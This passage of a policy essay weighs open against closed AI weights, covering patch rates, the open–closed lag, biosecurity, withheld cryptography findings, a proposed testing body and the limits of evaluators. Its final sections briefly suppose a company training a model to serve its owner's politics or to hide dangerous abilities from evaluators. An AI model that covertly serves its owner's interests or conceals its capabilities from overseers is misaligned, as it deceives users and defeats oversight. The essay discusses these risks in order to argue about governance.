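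Holding a model back is useful only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

The time is also short, because open models follow closed ones quickly. Alexander puts the lag at about six months, Mozilla at about four, and Hugging Face's autumn report at two to five. Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Lambert instead expects the best open models to fall further behind. He may be right, since METR's more recent figure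 for the best models is a doubling every 3.6 months. Mozilla signed the July letter and Hugging Face hosts open models, so neither is neutral, but Alexander is, and his estimate of the lag is not far from theirs.

A lag of four to six months gives a software company enough time to write and distribute a fix if it hurries, but nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine that fast. The case for restricting open models is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Biology is also roughly where Amodei puts the emphasis, and Ng's examples support his own position least there.

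Alexander would still wait. He expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks governments will act after the first small disaster. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small disaster might not come first. If effectiveness doubled every four months, going from twice to a thousand times would take only three years. More seriously, a ban after the first attack would not remove the models people had already downloaded, including any released after the one the attacker used.

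### The cryptography findings

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, working separately, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid.

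Here open research is the danger, because an attacker would need only an explanation of the mathematics, not either company's weights. Li's comparison with physics fits badly because the publication itself would be the hazardous material. The marginal risk of publishing is high now, since hardly anyone else knows the methods and most of the internet still uses the older cryptography. The risk will fall as organisations replace that cryptography, which both companies plan to finish doing in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

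But if two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third probably can. Secrecy gains time here, as it did with Mythos, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

The episode also illustrates what worries people about concentrated power. Two companies and a few governments know which of the world's security systems are weak, and everyone else has to trust them not to use that knowledge. Telling the government first was reasonable, since it can warn the operators of important networks. But intelligence agencies also break codes, and outsiders can't check what they do with the information in the meantime.

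### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis called for an American standards body so that control of the most dangerous models would not rest solely with their makers. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that polices them under government supervision. Leading AI companies would fund the new body, but most of its board would be independent, with places for technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

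Under the proposal described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Benchmarks would determine which models were strong enough to need testing, so most small developers would be exempt.

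Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if the testers missed something. Thirty days may therefore be enough for a closed model but too short for an open one. The proposal is weakest against foreign models. An American body could keep the next Kimi out of American products, but anyone, including criminals, could still download it from a server abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too.

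The proposal is also open to Ng's charge that incumbents write rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agree on independent tests and on a body that can limit access to dangerous models. When the three largest closed developers want the same regulator and at least one proposes to pay for it, their smaller competitors have reason to look closely at who sits on its board. The independent majority and the open-source seats are sensible protections, but their value would depend largely on who appointed those members and on whether the body could set its own fees or had to ask the companies for money.

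### Checking power without releasing weights

Outside evaluators and laws can do part of what open weights do. An evaluator with good access can find out that a company is hiding a dangerous ability or training a model to serve its owner's interests, and a law can force the company to stop. By December 2026 the companies were asking for such laws. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

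Evaluators still depend on the companies they examine. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a blog post by pgasawa, objects that developers decide who gets access, what they may look at and how much they may publish. For example, Anthropic cut METR's October assessment of the company, removing most of the evidence that METR thought most informative. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would help if the law also settled what they could publish.

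Even excellent evaluators would not reduce other kinds of power. They do not lower prices, and a university still can't retrain a closed model after an evaluator has approved it. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through paid services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter, and the figure overstates the concentration somewhat because it leaves out companies that run open models themselves. Competition law and publicly funded computers for researchers would do more to limit these kinds of power than safety tests would.

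Legal oversight also gives power to the government. In the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 temporarily. This showed that officials can stop a closed model, which may reassure people who want AI companies to answer to the law. But everybody who relied on Fable 5 lost it at once, and a less scrupulous government could do the same to a company that displeased it. Nobody could have cut off people who were running an open model on their own machines.

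Delayed release would be a partial compromise. A company could publish a model's weights once other open models had reached about the same level, when doing so would add little risk. Researchers would get good models a few months late, which would address much of Li's concern. The delay would do little about the power of the leading companies, whose best customers will pay for the newest model.

### What would show either side wrong

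Ng's position would be hard to defend if attackers used open models to do serious damage that a closed developer would have noticed and stopped. A better biology trial could give an earlier answer by testing current models on harmless tasks. It would compare people who have the internet, people who also have a closed model with its safeguards, and people who have an open model without safeguards. The argument about weights is about the difference between the last two groups. If that difference were large, Ng could no longer rely on the difficulty of laboratory work to support his position.

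Amodei would have to reconsider if open models passed the level he considers dangerous and circulated for two years without an increase in successful attacks. His case for chip controls would fail if a Chinese company trained the world's best model on Chinese chips. It would also be weaker if an American company or government abused its closed models and the evaluators did not notice.

That last kind of evidence is hard to get. A cyberattack on a hospital is obvious within hours, but a company could make its chatbot favour its owner's politics for years before anyone outside could prove it. So if the next few years pass without attacks or scandals, that will be fairly good evidence that open models are safe, but much poorer evidence that closed companies are.
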